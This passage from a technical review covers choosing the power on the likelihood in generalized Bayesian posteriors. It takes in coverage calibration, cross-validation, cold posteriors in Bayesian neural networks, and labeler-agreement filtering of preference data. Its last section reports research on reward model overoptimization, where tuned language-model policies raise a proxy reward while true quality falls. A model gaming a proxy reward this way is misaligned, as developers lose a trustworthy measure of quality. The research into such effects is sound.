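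In the third test, the noise had heavy tails but didn't depend on the predictors. Wu and Martin drew it from Student t distributions with five, four and three degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean more extreme values. Coverage was between 94% and 97% for every rule except bootstrap matching, which ranged from 81% to 94%. This was an easier test, because a regression that estimates its own noise variance already gives coefficient intervals of about the right width when the noise is unrelated to the predictors. The best power is then close to 1, so a rule can succeed by keeping the power near 1.

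Wu and Martin noted that nobody had formally proved that coverage calibration delivers valid intervals. Some theory now exists for a related rule, which slightly changes the weight of each observation to estimate how much a result would vary. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) sets out how accurate the simulation must be for that rule to be calibrated in large samples. A fixed number of posterior draws may not be enough as the data grow.

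### The same estimate with different intervals

The choice of rule made no visible difference to the accuracy of the estimates in these regressions. In the severe case, with samples of 100, the mean squared error of the posterior mean was 0.07 under all four rules, although the average powers ranged from 0.54 to 2.45.

The 2023 theorem by Ray and colleagues explains this. At any fixed power, the posterior mean $\bar\theta_\eta$ has the limiting distribution of the maximum-likelihood estimate:

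$$\sqrt{n}\,(\bar\theta_\eta - \theta^*) \to N\big(0,\; V^{-1}DV^{-1}\big),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the pseudo-true parameter and the covariance is the sandwich covariance. The power η doesn't appear on the right. A developer who fits a reward model to plenty of comparisons and tunes a policy on the posterior mean reward would therefore get nearly the same policy from any fixed power.

### Intervals around the wrong value

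A rule for choosing the power is only as good as its target. Wu and Martin's medical example gave the rules the wrong target by using a logistic curve of the wrong shape to estimate the smallest improvement that patients notice. The true curve was the cumulative distribution of a mixture, with 70% of its weight centered at 5 and 30% at 7, 8 or 9. The logistic curve fits worse as the second center moves away from the first.

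With the second center at 7, coverage was between 92% and 95% in samples of 100 and between 89% and 93% in samples of 400. With the second center at 9, coverage was about 75% at best in samples of 100 and fell to between 23% and 29% in samples of 400. In those larger samples, the estimate was typically off by about 0.5, but the calibrated intervals extended only about 0.35 to either side.

Coverage calibration failed because it treats the estimate from the original data as the truth. That estimate approaches the pseudo-true parameter of the logistic model, which in this example isn't the threshold that patients care about. The rule can therefore calibrate coverage of that parameter correctly and still produce intervals that miss the threshold. In the severe cases it chose average powers between 0.82 and 0.96, so it widened the intervals only a little.

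The fix was to use a loss that counts misclassified patients. The table shows how this affected coverage in the severe case, based on 500 simulated data sets for each sample size.

| Posterior and rule | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic likelihood, coverage calibration | 74% | 53% | 24% |
| Logistic likelihood, SafeBayes | 75% | 56% | 29% |
| Misclassification loss, coverage calibration | 97% | 96% | 96% |
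| Misclassification loss, SafeBayes | 80% | 69% | 62% |

The new loss was necessary but not sufficient. With it, SafeBayes chose a power near 1, while calibration chose powers that fell from 0.41 to 0.23 as the sample grew. In this case SafeBayes gave worse intervals but better point estimates of the threshold, with a mean squared error of 0.08 in samples of 400, against 0.19 under calibration.

The repair also increases error when the original model is nearly right. In the mild case with 400 patients, the mean squared error was 0.015 with the logistic likelihood and 0.033 with the calibrated misclassification loss. The misclassification loss only counts mistakes, so it discards information that a roughly correct probability model can use.

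### Predictions that barely depend on the power

*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with enough data, different powers predict almost equally well. Once the posterior has concentrated, the parameter values that a Bayesian prediction averages over are nearly identical, so making the posterior two or three times wider hardly changes the average. Choosing the power that predicts best therefore gives little guidance when data are plentiful, although it seems to avoid the question of which parameter matters.

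They illustrated this with 1,000 sets of data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model was correct, with only the mean unknown. They varied the power from 0.01 to 100 and measured how far each predictive distribution was from the true one. The curves were essentially flat over most of that range, even at moderate sample sizes. For a flat prior, the average KL divergence from the true distribution has an exact formula:

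$$\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta n}\right)+\frac{1+1/n}{2\,(1+1/(\eta n))}-\frac12.$$

The table evaluates it in thousandths of a nat.

| Power η | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.1 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.050 |

The best power is 1, as it should be for a correct model. But at a sample size of 100, it beats an infinite power, which puts the whole posterior on the maximum-likelihood estimate, by only 0.000025 nats per prediction. Error in estimating the mean adds about $1/(2n)$ nats to the loss at any reasonable power. A low power η adds about another $1/(4\eta^2n^2)$, which is comparable only when η is as small as about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

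This makes the search for the power that gives the best predictions ill-defined in practice. When McLatchie and colleagues chose the power by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, small samples usually led to a power of either zero or infinity. If there is any chance of choosing infinity, the chosen power has infinite variance across data sets.

Small samples can be exceptions. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening but doesn't happen in any of five trials, which occurs about 1% of the time. An infinite power leads to the prediction that the event will never happen, and any finite power gives a better prediction. In a similar experiment with yes-or-no outcomes, the power still affected predictions for some data sets of 100 outcomes. A good prior is another exception. When McLatchie and colleagues centered a fairly narrow prior on the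 true mean, small powers gave much better predictions than a power of 1 until there was enough data to make up the difference.

The curves also flattened when the data had heavier tails than the model assumed. But the theory requires the posterior to concentrate, so it does not cover Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior or neural networks. In models it does cover, changing the power cannot fix predictions that are wrong because the model assumes the wrong noise distribution. If an analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, then with 10,000 measurements a nominal 95% prediction interval contains about 67% of new measurements, whether the power is 0.1 or 10. The analyst would need to widen the noise distribution to fix this.

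### Where cross-validation sends the power

That conclusion holds for powers between fixed limits, but a rule that searches over all powers can select one outside any such limits. In a 2026 paper, Ray and colleagues studied which powers several rules select. They simulated regressions with three predictors whose true coefficients were 1, −0.5 and 0.1, and fitted a model that left out the first predictor and assumed a noise variance of 1. The missing predictor raised the real noise variance to 2. In a second version, the first coefficient was zero, so the model was correct. They applied the rules to 1,000 data sets at sample sizes of 100, 1,000 and 5,000, except that SafeBayes was so slow that they ran it on only 100 data sets of the largest size.

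As the sample size $n$ grew, the power chosen by SafeBayes leveled off at a constant, as did the power chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation with squared prediction errors. With Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the log probability of each left-out observation, the power fell toward zero in the misspecified model, roughly in proportion to $n^{-1.04}$.

The two kinds of cross-validation gave very different values of η because squared error depends only on the center of a prediction, while log probability also depends on its spread. The misspecified model assumes too little noise, so its predictions are too narrow. Lowering η can widen them only by increasing uncertainty about the coefficients, which adds variance proportional to 1/(ηn). To keep that variance from vanishing as n grows, η has to fall at about the rate 1/n. The posterior that predicts better by log probability therefore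 remains uncertain about the coefficients however much data the analyst collects.

When the model was correct, Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite power for about half of the large data sets. For the rest, the power fell roughly as $n^{-0.63}$. Choosing the power by squared error on a single held-out 30% of the data produced a similar split, whether or not the model was correct. Chance helps to explain the split, because a finite power shrinks the estimated coefficients toward zero, which improves predictions if the training data happened to make the coefficients too large and worsens them if it made them too small.

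The 1/n pattern did not appear in real data. Ray and colleagues drew repeated subsamples from a 1988 survey of 28,155 men's wages and fitted three regressions, two of which omitted a relevant term. SafeBayes chose powers close to 1, and Bayesian cross-validation always chose an effectively infinite power. Cross-validation would be expected to do this if the model already assumed too much noise, because the extra spread from a lower power would then make the predictions worse. Omitting a relevant term therefore doesn't determine whether cross-validation raises or lowers the power.

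A posterior predictive check can be even less informative. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that Zafar and Nicholls's rule cannot use the data to choose the power in a basic normal regression. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, every power gives the same result on the check. If the variance is unknown and has a standard noninformative prior, the result depends only on the power, the sample size and the number of predictors. The choice is therefore fixed before anyone sees the data, and it is usually the lowest power on the list. In simulations with 80 observations, the rule chose 0.1. Its 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from an ordinary posterior. Le stresses that the proof doesn't apply to the model of word meanings for which Zafar and Nicholls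 developed the rule.

### When a falling power moves the estimate

Ray and colleagues found that once the power is below $1/\sqrt{n}$, lowering it further moves the posterior mean away from the maximum-likelihood estimate. This threshold comes from comparing the prior's effect on the posterior mean with the sampling error.

The prior pulls the estimate with a strength equal to some fixed number of observations, while the data count as only ηn observations. The posterior mean therefore differs from the maximum-likelihood estimate by an amount of order 1/(ηn). The estimate's own sampling error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

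$$\frac{1/(\eta n)}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}.$$

If η falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, this ratio goes to zero and the prior's pull becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. If η falls faster, the pull dominates. In ridge regression, where the penalty on large coefficients has weight λ = 1/(ηn), the bias from the penalty becomes as large as the sampling error at the same threshold.

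Ray and colleagues checked the threshold in a logistic regression. As $n$ increased, the gap between the posterior mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate, relative to the sampling error, shrank when the power was proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, stayed about constant when it was proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, and grew when it was proportional to $n^{-3/4}$.

The posterior can look reasonable even well below this threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 measurements with a mean of 1 and a standard normal prior, a power of η = 0.001 makes the data count as ten observations, so the posterior mean is 10/11, or about 0.91. That is nine standard errors from the sample mean, but the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.30, so the sample mean is still well inside the posterior. More generally, the posterior remains approximately normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate as long as η falls more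 slowly than 1/n. If η falls as fast as 1/n, the prior affects the posterior's shape however large the sample.

### More held-out data for the same training set

McLatchie and colleagues let the training set grow until every power makes nearly the same predictions. Lee and colleagues replied that the power can be learned from predictions if the training set stays fixed and the number of held-out observations, $J$, grows instead. Each power then gives a fixed predictive distribution, and enough held-out data will show which power predicts better. Under regularity conditions, uncertainty about the best predictive power shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$.

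Both results are correct, but the amount of held-out data needed to detect the best power's advantage varies widely. Suppose the mean of 100 normal measurements is one standard error from the truth. If the model is correct, the best power is 1, but it beats an infinite power by only 0.000025 nats per new measurement. That difference would only equal its own standard error with roughly 80,000 held-out measurements. If the real standard deviation is 2 and the model assumes 1, the best power for prediction is about 0.003. It beats a power of 1 by about 0.8 nats per new measurement, which a few dozen held-out measurements would be enough to detect.

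However, at that power the posterior standard deviation for the mean is about 1.7, almost nine times the sample mean's real standard deviation of 0.2. Held-out data can identify this power very precisely, but that doesn't make it suitable for estimating the mean. An analyst has to decide whether the posterior is for prediction or estimation before choosing a rule.

Lee and colleagues' estimation rule, which targets the pseudo-true parameter, has the opposite limitation, in that uncertainty about the power never disappears. More held-out data locate the parameter more precisely, but the single training set provides only one estimation error for judging how wide the posterior should be. In a simulation with 90 training observations from two sources, one of which had 10% outliers, the distribution over powers narrowed steadily under the prediction rule as $J$ grew, but settled into a broad shape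 under the estimation rule.

In this analysis, the power that predicts best can also be infinite or zero. It can be infinite when the model's noise level is too high and the training estimate happens to be accurate, and zero when the training estimate is so far off that the prior alone predicts better.

Lee and colleagues choose the power on the held-out part of a data set, then use the same power on all the data. Their experiments support this, but it assumes that the best power doesn't change much with the size of the training set. In Ray and colleagues' misspecified regression, the best power for prediction fell roughly as 1/n, so a power chosen on half the data would be about twice as high as the best one for the full data set.

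## Why do Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a power above one?

The corrections so far mostly lower the power on the likelihood, but researchers working with Bayesian neural networks have more often raised it. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights and predicts by averaging many networks drawn from the posterior, whereas ordinary training produces a single network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that these averages predicted held-out data better at a temperature T = 1/η below 1, where the posterior is narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. They called this the cold posterior effect, and their paper started a debate about its cause.

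### Two ways to cool a posterior

Some researchers raise the likelihood $L(\theta)$ and the prior to the power 1/T together, and others raise only the likelihood:

$$\big[L(\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T} \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(\theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta).$$

The second form is the power posterior with η = 1/T. *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) points out that the two forms differ only in the width of the prior if the prior is normal. Raising a normal density with variance $v$ to the power 1/T gives a normal density with variance $Tv$, after rescaling. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 with a prior variance of 1 is therefore the same as cooling only the likelihood with a prior variance of 0.01. An experiment that cools the whole posterior both counts the data more heavily and pulls the weights harder toward zero.

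Cooling the likelihood alone is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty in the objective that the Gibbs posterior minimizes, where T, or 1/η, is the penalty's weight. Wenzel and colleagues list several teams that had already used weights between 0.00001 and 0.5 because those weights gave better predictions.

### The result that opened the debate

Wenzel and colleagues cooled the whole posterior of two networks. The first was a ResNet-20, a ten-class image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy and log loss both improved significantly at temperatures below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged networks beat a single conventionally trained network, which had an accuracy of 92.2% and itself beat the ordinary posterior. The second network was trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. It performed best at temperatures between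 about 0.01 and 0.2.

These are large departures from Bayes' rule. At T = 0.0001, the likelihood counts every image 10,000 times.

Sampling errors were an obvious possible explanation, because nobody can compute these posteriors exactly. Wenzel and colleagues therefore generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, for which T = 1 must be best on average. It was best with both their fast sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method without the fast sampler's bias. Changing the number of images per training step made little difference. Averaging more networks did not solve the problem either. Extrapolating to infinitely many draws gave a log loss of 0.341 on CIFAR-10 at T = 1, still worse than at lower temperatures.

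Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the reason a power above one often improves predictions. When they drew weights from the standard normal prior, each network assigned most CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the benefit of a power above one.

### Data augmentation

The CIFAR-10 experiments used data augmentation, training the network on randomly flipped and shifted versions of the images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) concluded in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that this was the main cause of the cold posterior effect. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, using as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. At T = 1, the averaged networks had better accuracy and log loss than an ensemble of 50 conventionally trained networks.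 They also reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, and the effect disappeared.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain how augmentation could have this result. Suppose there are $K$ versions of each image, and the sampler picks one at random at each step. On average, each version then contributes 1/K of its log-likelihood, so the sampler approaches

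$$p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i\,|\,t_j(x_i),\theta\big)^{1/K},$$

where $t_j(x_i)$ is the $j$th version of image $x_i$. If the network's predictions for the different versions were unrelated, the original image would count as only 1/K of an observation, and T = 1/K would restore its full weight. If all the versions were identical, the $K$ factors would multiply back to one full observation, and cooling would overcount it. Real augmentations fall between these extremes, so knowing $K$ doesn't determine the right power.

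Other evidence suggests that the factor 1/K is only part of the explanation. Kapoor and colleagues note that Nabarro and colleagues built a proper likelihood by averaging each image's predictions over its augmented versions, and still found a cold posterior effect. In the doctoral thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) compared ordinary augmentation with an artificial kind that scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Cooling lowered the sampled networks' average test loss with ordinary augmentation but raised it with scrambled images. Extra weight on the augmented images therefore helps only if they carry real information about the task.

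Augmentation can't explain the result on film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues didn't augment the text. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried on those reviews. But they used a prior variance of 1/40, while Wenzel and colleagues used 1. Since Wenzel and colleagues cooled the whole posterior, lowering T to 1/40 also lowered their prior variance to 1/40, so part of their improvement may have come from the narrower prior. The two teams also used different samplers, which makes it hard to isolate the cause.

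Even without augmentation, T = 1 was not always best. When Izmailov and colleagues tested their networks on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, the Bayesian average did worse than a single conventional network at high levels of corruption, and cooling significantly improved the average.

### Priors that do not resemble trained weights

In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked for better priors by examining the weights of conventionally trained networks. In fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, extreme weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, weights at neighboring positions in a filter were correlated.

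They then built each pattern into a prior. Heavy-tailed priors improved the accuracy of fully connected networks at T = 1 and removed or even reversed the cold posterior effect. Correlated priors also improved the accuracy of ResNets, but slightly increased the effect. A prior can therefore be better than the standard one without making T = 1 the best temperature.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that the effect in fully connected networks was tiny to begin with, about 0.25% of test accuracy on one data set of clothing images. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior mattered little on film reviews, where three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. A poor prior does seem to cause the effect in some networks, but these results make it an unlikely explanation for the large effects in image classifiers.

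### Too much assumed label noise

In regression, an analyst can set a variance to state how noisy the measurements are, but a standard classifier has no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues argue that it therefore treats carefully checked labels as quite unreliable.

Their argument starts with a single training image and $C$ possible classes. Suppose that, before seeing the label, every set of class probabilities is equally likely. Observing the label once gives its class a posterior mean probability of 2/(C + 1). With ten classes this is only 18%, even for an image whose label is certainly right. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T is equivalent to observing the label 1/T times, and the mean becomes

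$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T}.$$

At T = 0.001, this is 99.1% for ten classes. In their own test on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, 0.001 was also the best temperature for the standard likelihood. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a prior over network weights doesn't make all class probabilities equally likely, and labels of similar images reinforce one another.

Kapoor and colleagues also tried building the assumption of low label noise directly into the model. They added a prior that favors confident predictions on the training images, whichever class those predictions pick. With this prior, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was roughly the same at every temperature, and T = 1 was close to the best, even with augmentation. However, the method has a parameter that controls how strongly the prior favors confidence, which they set to one millionth. The analyst still has to decide how reliable the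 labels are, but can express that decision in the model.

### Cooling as a cure for underfitting

Zhang connects these explanations by showing what they must have in common. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the total log loss on the training data, and consider a posterior with power η on the likelihood alone. Its average training loss changes with η at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[\ell(\theta)] = -\operatorname{Var}_{\eta}\big(\ell(\theta)\big) \le 0.$$

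Raising the power therefore never increases the average training loss. If it also lowers the loss on new data, the ordinary posterior had room to improve on both, which is what Zhang means by underfitting. A cold posterior effect thus always implies underfitting. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't identify the reason for the underfitting.

Misspecification does not always call for cooling. Zhang demonstrated this with linear regressions whose posteriors have exact formulas, so sampling errors could not affect the results. A power above 1 predicted better when the model assumed more noise than the data had, and a power below 1 predicted better when it assumed less. The effect of assuming too much noise was much weaker with 50 data points than with 5.

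In Zhang's image experiments, the effect was weaker in a larger convolutional network than in a small one, as the underfitting account predicts. Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite, with the effect growing as networks became deeper or wider. Zhang attributes the conflict to the fact that Wenzel and colleagues also cooled the prior. Doing so can prevent the training loss from falling, so the derivative above doesn't apply to their results.

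### Labels that survived a vote

Aitchison derives a power above one from how people build data sets. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, includes an image only if several labelers agreed on what it showed. The makers of CIFAR-10 told labelers to leave out doubtful images, and one of the researchers then checked every label.

Suppose $S$ labelers look at an input $x$, and each independently chooses label $y$ with probability $p(y|x,\theta)$. A curator keeps the example only if all of them agree. The probability of keeping it with label $y$ is

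$$P(\text{kept with label } y\,|\,x,\theta) = \prod_{s=1}^{S} p(y|x,\theta) = p(y|x,\theta)^S,$$

and the probability of discarding it is $1 - \sum_y p(y|x,\theta)^S$. The curated data set reveals both the label and the fact that this input survived. The likelihood of a kept example is therefore $P(x)\,p(y|x,\theta)^S$, where $P(x)$ is the chance of drawing that input in the first place. Since $P(x)$ doesn't depend on θ, it has no effect on the posterior. What remains is the ordinary likelihood raised to the power η = S, or a temperature of 1/S.

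With three labelers and two labels, the numbers are:

| One labeler picks A | Kept as A | Kept as B | Discarded | Share of A among kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 63% | 92.7% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 0.01% | 14.3% | 99.99% |

A kept example represents three labels, but the standard likelihood counts one. The power η = 3 restores the other two.

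Aitchison's model also resolves the objection that cold posteriors don't use a proper likelihood, whose probabilities must add up to one. When $p$ is 0.8, for example, the cubed probabilities of the two labels add up to only 0.52. Wenzel and colleagues noted that an extra class could supply the missing probability, but dismissed the idea because no such class appears in the data. In Aitchison's model, the missing 0.48 is the probability that the curator throws the example away.

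The power $S$ is exact for the kept examples, but a complete likelihood would also include the discarded ones, which are rarely available. In Aitchison's simulations, T = 1 was best when the model used the correct likelihood with the discarded inputs included. When the training and test data contained only kept examples and the model used the standard likelihood, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S.

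Three experiments on real images support the account. In the first, Aitchison used two sets of galaxy photographs, each photograph with about 50 volunteer classifications. One set was chosen at random, and the other contained the photographs on which volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set and by about 20% on the random one. Cooling may still have had an effect on the random set because both sets used augmentation.

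The second experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for which other researchers had collected about 50 new labels each. Training on only the original label for each image produced a large cold posterior effect, which nearly disappeared when training used all 50 labels. Aitchison agrees that 50 labels strengthen the likelihood in much the same way as cooling does, but regards this as the point rather than a flaw, since a Bayesian should count every label that people actually gave.

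In the third experiment, Aitchison replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise increased, the cold posterior effect shrank and then reversed. We would expect this pattern if cooling works by treating labels as more reliable, but a bad prior over weights would not obviously produce it. The result therefore supports Kapoor and colleagues' explanation as well as Aitchison's, and can't distinguish between them.

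### Preference data filtered for agreement

The same reasoning applies to a developer who asks three labelers about each pair of responses and keeps only the unanimous comparisons. Each kept comparison contains three judgments, so a posterior over reward parameters should give it a power of 3. But the filter also changes the rewards. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with a reward gap of Δr, the odds that a kept comparison favors the better response are

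$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{3} = e^{3\Delta r}.$$

A reward model fitted to enough of these comparisons will therefore learn a gap of 3Δr. If one labeler prefers the better response 80% of the time, the true gap is 1.39, but the filtered data give 4.16. The power η = 3 narrows the posterior around 4.16 without moving it, so to correct the error the developer needs to include the discarded pairs or divide the fitted gaps by 3.

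Requiring unanimity doesn't help if the labelers share a bias. Suppose each of them picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. After filtering, the longer answer wins 92.7% of the kept comparisons, and its unearned reward rises from 0.85 to 2.54. The filter also removes most of the disagreement that might have helped the developer notice the bias.

Aitchison's derivation also requires independent labelers. If all three judge every pair by the same cue, such as a confident tone, they always agree and the filter discards nothing. Three such labels contain no more information than one, so the correct power is 1 instead of 3.

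Filtering can also distort the evaluation. In one simulation, Aitchison trained the model only on examples that passed the filter but tested it on the discarded ones as well, and the best temperature stayed near 1. A developer who chooses the power using held-out comparisons that passed the same filter may therefore choose one that works only on easy pairs.

### Temperature in Bayesian Q-learning

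Reinforcement learning is a harder test for cold posteriors because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty may stop exploring too early. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the future reward of each available action. A Bayesian version keeps a posterior over the network that makes these estimates, draws one network at a time, and acts on that network's estimates. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested this method at temperatures from 0 to 1. Setting T = 0 amounts to using only the best-fitting weights found by each of ten parallel searches.

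Colder posteriors earned more reward in all four of the simple arcade games tested, including Breakout, even though the other settings had been tuned on that game for T = 1. The best-fitting networks also did better on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration. Neither data augmentation nor human curation of labels can be the cause, because the experiments used no augmentation and the agent generates its own data.

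van der Vaart and colleagues traced part of the effect to the prior. As in Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected networks, the trained weights had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A heavy-tailed prior improved the results at T = 1. A prior fitted to networks trained on other games did better still, and nearly closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0 in three of the four games. Neither change had much effect at T = 0.

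The likelihood was also wrong. The method assumes that the agent's prediction errors are normally distributed, but statistical tests rejected this in every environment examined. The researchers then gave the agent an error distribution learned from an already trained agent. With this more realistic likelihood, T = 1 beat T = 0 in three games, and the agent failed to learn the fourth. But removing the cold posterior effect did not improve performance. Rewards were much lower overall than with the normal likelihood and the learned prior, probably because the new likelihood made the network harder to train.

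McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough data, predictions barely depend on the power. That is little help here, because the agent starts with almost no data and its early choices determine what it sees next.

### Which direction to correct

Whether the power η should be above or below 1 depends on the kind of misspecification. It should be below 1 when the data are noisier than the model assumes or the observations depend on one another, and above 1 when the labels are cleaner than the model assumes or summarize several independent judgments. A single data set can have both problems. If a developer keeps comparisons on which three independent labelers agree, and then accidentally includes each one ten times, the correct power is 3/10. Calculating it requires knowing how people collected the data, which may not be clear from the finished comparisons.

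The power corresponds to 1/β, so a colder posterior means a weaker KL penalty. The three-labeler filter already triples the fitted reward gaps, so tuning at an unchanged β moves the policy's log-odds three times as far as the unfiltered rewards would. A developer shouldn't also cut β to a third in response to the filter, because that would move the log-odds nine times as far and count the labelers' agreement twice.

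## What happens to true quality as the KL coefficient varies?

Researchers need two scores to see how changing the KL coefficient β affects quality. Training optimizes the proxy reward, while a separate gold reward stands for true quality. If training raises the proxy reward far enough, the gold reward often starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

### A law for the rise and fall

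Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this fall in true quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They built 100,000 synthetic comparisons by always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these for testing, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and tuned policies against the proxies.

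The labels contained no random noise, and more comparisons generally led to higher gold rewards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about misspecified feedback, such as a labeler's preference for long answers.

For policies tuned by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $R$ is the gain in gold reward, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. The formula probably fails very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite. Its slope elsewhere is $a - b - b\log d$, which is zero at

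$$d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(a/b-1)} \quad\text{and}\quad R(d^*) = b\,d^*.$$

The location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. If $a/b = 3$, the gold reward peaks at about 55 nats, but increasing $b$ by 10% moves the peak to about 32 nats.

The height of the curve near the peak is much less sensitive. A policy at $k$ times the best $d$ achieves a fraction $k(1-\log k)$ of the maximum gain, for any $a$ and $b$.

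| KL divergence relative to the best | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best gold gain | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

Under this law, stopping at a quarter of the best divergence loses 15% of the possible gain, while continuing to four times the best divergence loses 39%. A developer who thinks overshooting and undershooting are equally likely should therefore choose a β somewhat larger than their best estimate.

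The law gives a best divergence, which must be converted to a best β. For normally distributed proxy rewards with variance $v$, the closed-form optimum has $d = \sqrt{v/2}\,/\beta$, so the best coefficient would be $\sqrt{v/2}\;e^{1-a/b}$. With $v = 1$ and $a/b = 3$, this is about 0.096. This conversion assumes that training reaches the optimum, and fitting $a$ and $b$ requires gold rewards.

Some regularities make the law useful for prediction. Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for proxies of every size, while $b$ changed smoothly with size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

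The best KL divergence differs between optimization methods, however. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This moves the output distribution by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to produce both the rise and the fall in true quality. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy reward.

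### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was about the same for every β. A larger β only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so they compared the penalty to early stopping. A developer could therefore reach the same point on the gold curve by raising β or by ending the run sooner. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

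In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. The closed form predicts this, since the optimal policy has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports the same pattern in models with 8 billion parameters, where a larger β achieved the same training reward at a lower KL divergence. But the extra proxy reward in the 2022 experiments brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so it only widened the gap between the two.

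Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the drift from the initial policy even without a KL penalty (β = 0). The PPO limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues did not know why.

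### The same hump in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set.

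Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 2022 logarithmic law fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well. The choice between the last two curves matters for overshooting, because at four times the best KL divergence, 61% of the gain remains under the logarithmic law and none remains under the quadratic in $d$.

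Even within a single pass through the data, the loosely constrained runs tended to reach their highest win rates after about a quarter of the comparisons. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. How far a model moved from its reference at a given β also depended on its size and the training algorithm. The smallest model moved much further than the larger ones, and IPO generally produced less movement than DPO.

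With DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and one training statistic, its accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. A developer therefore can't find the peak in true quality by checking how well the policy fits the comparisons.

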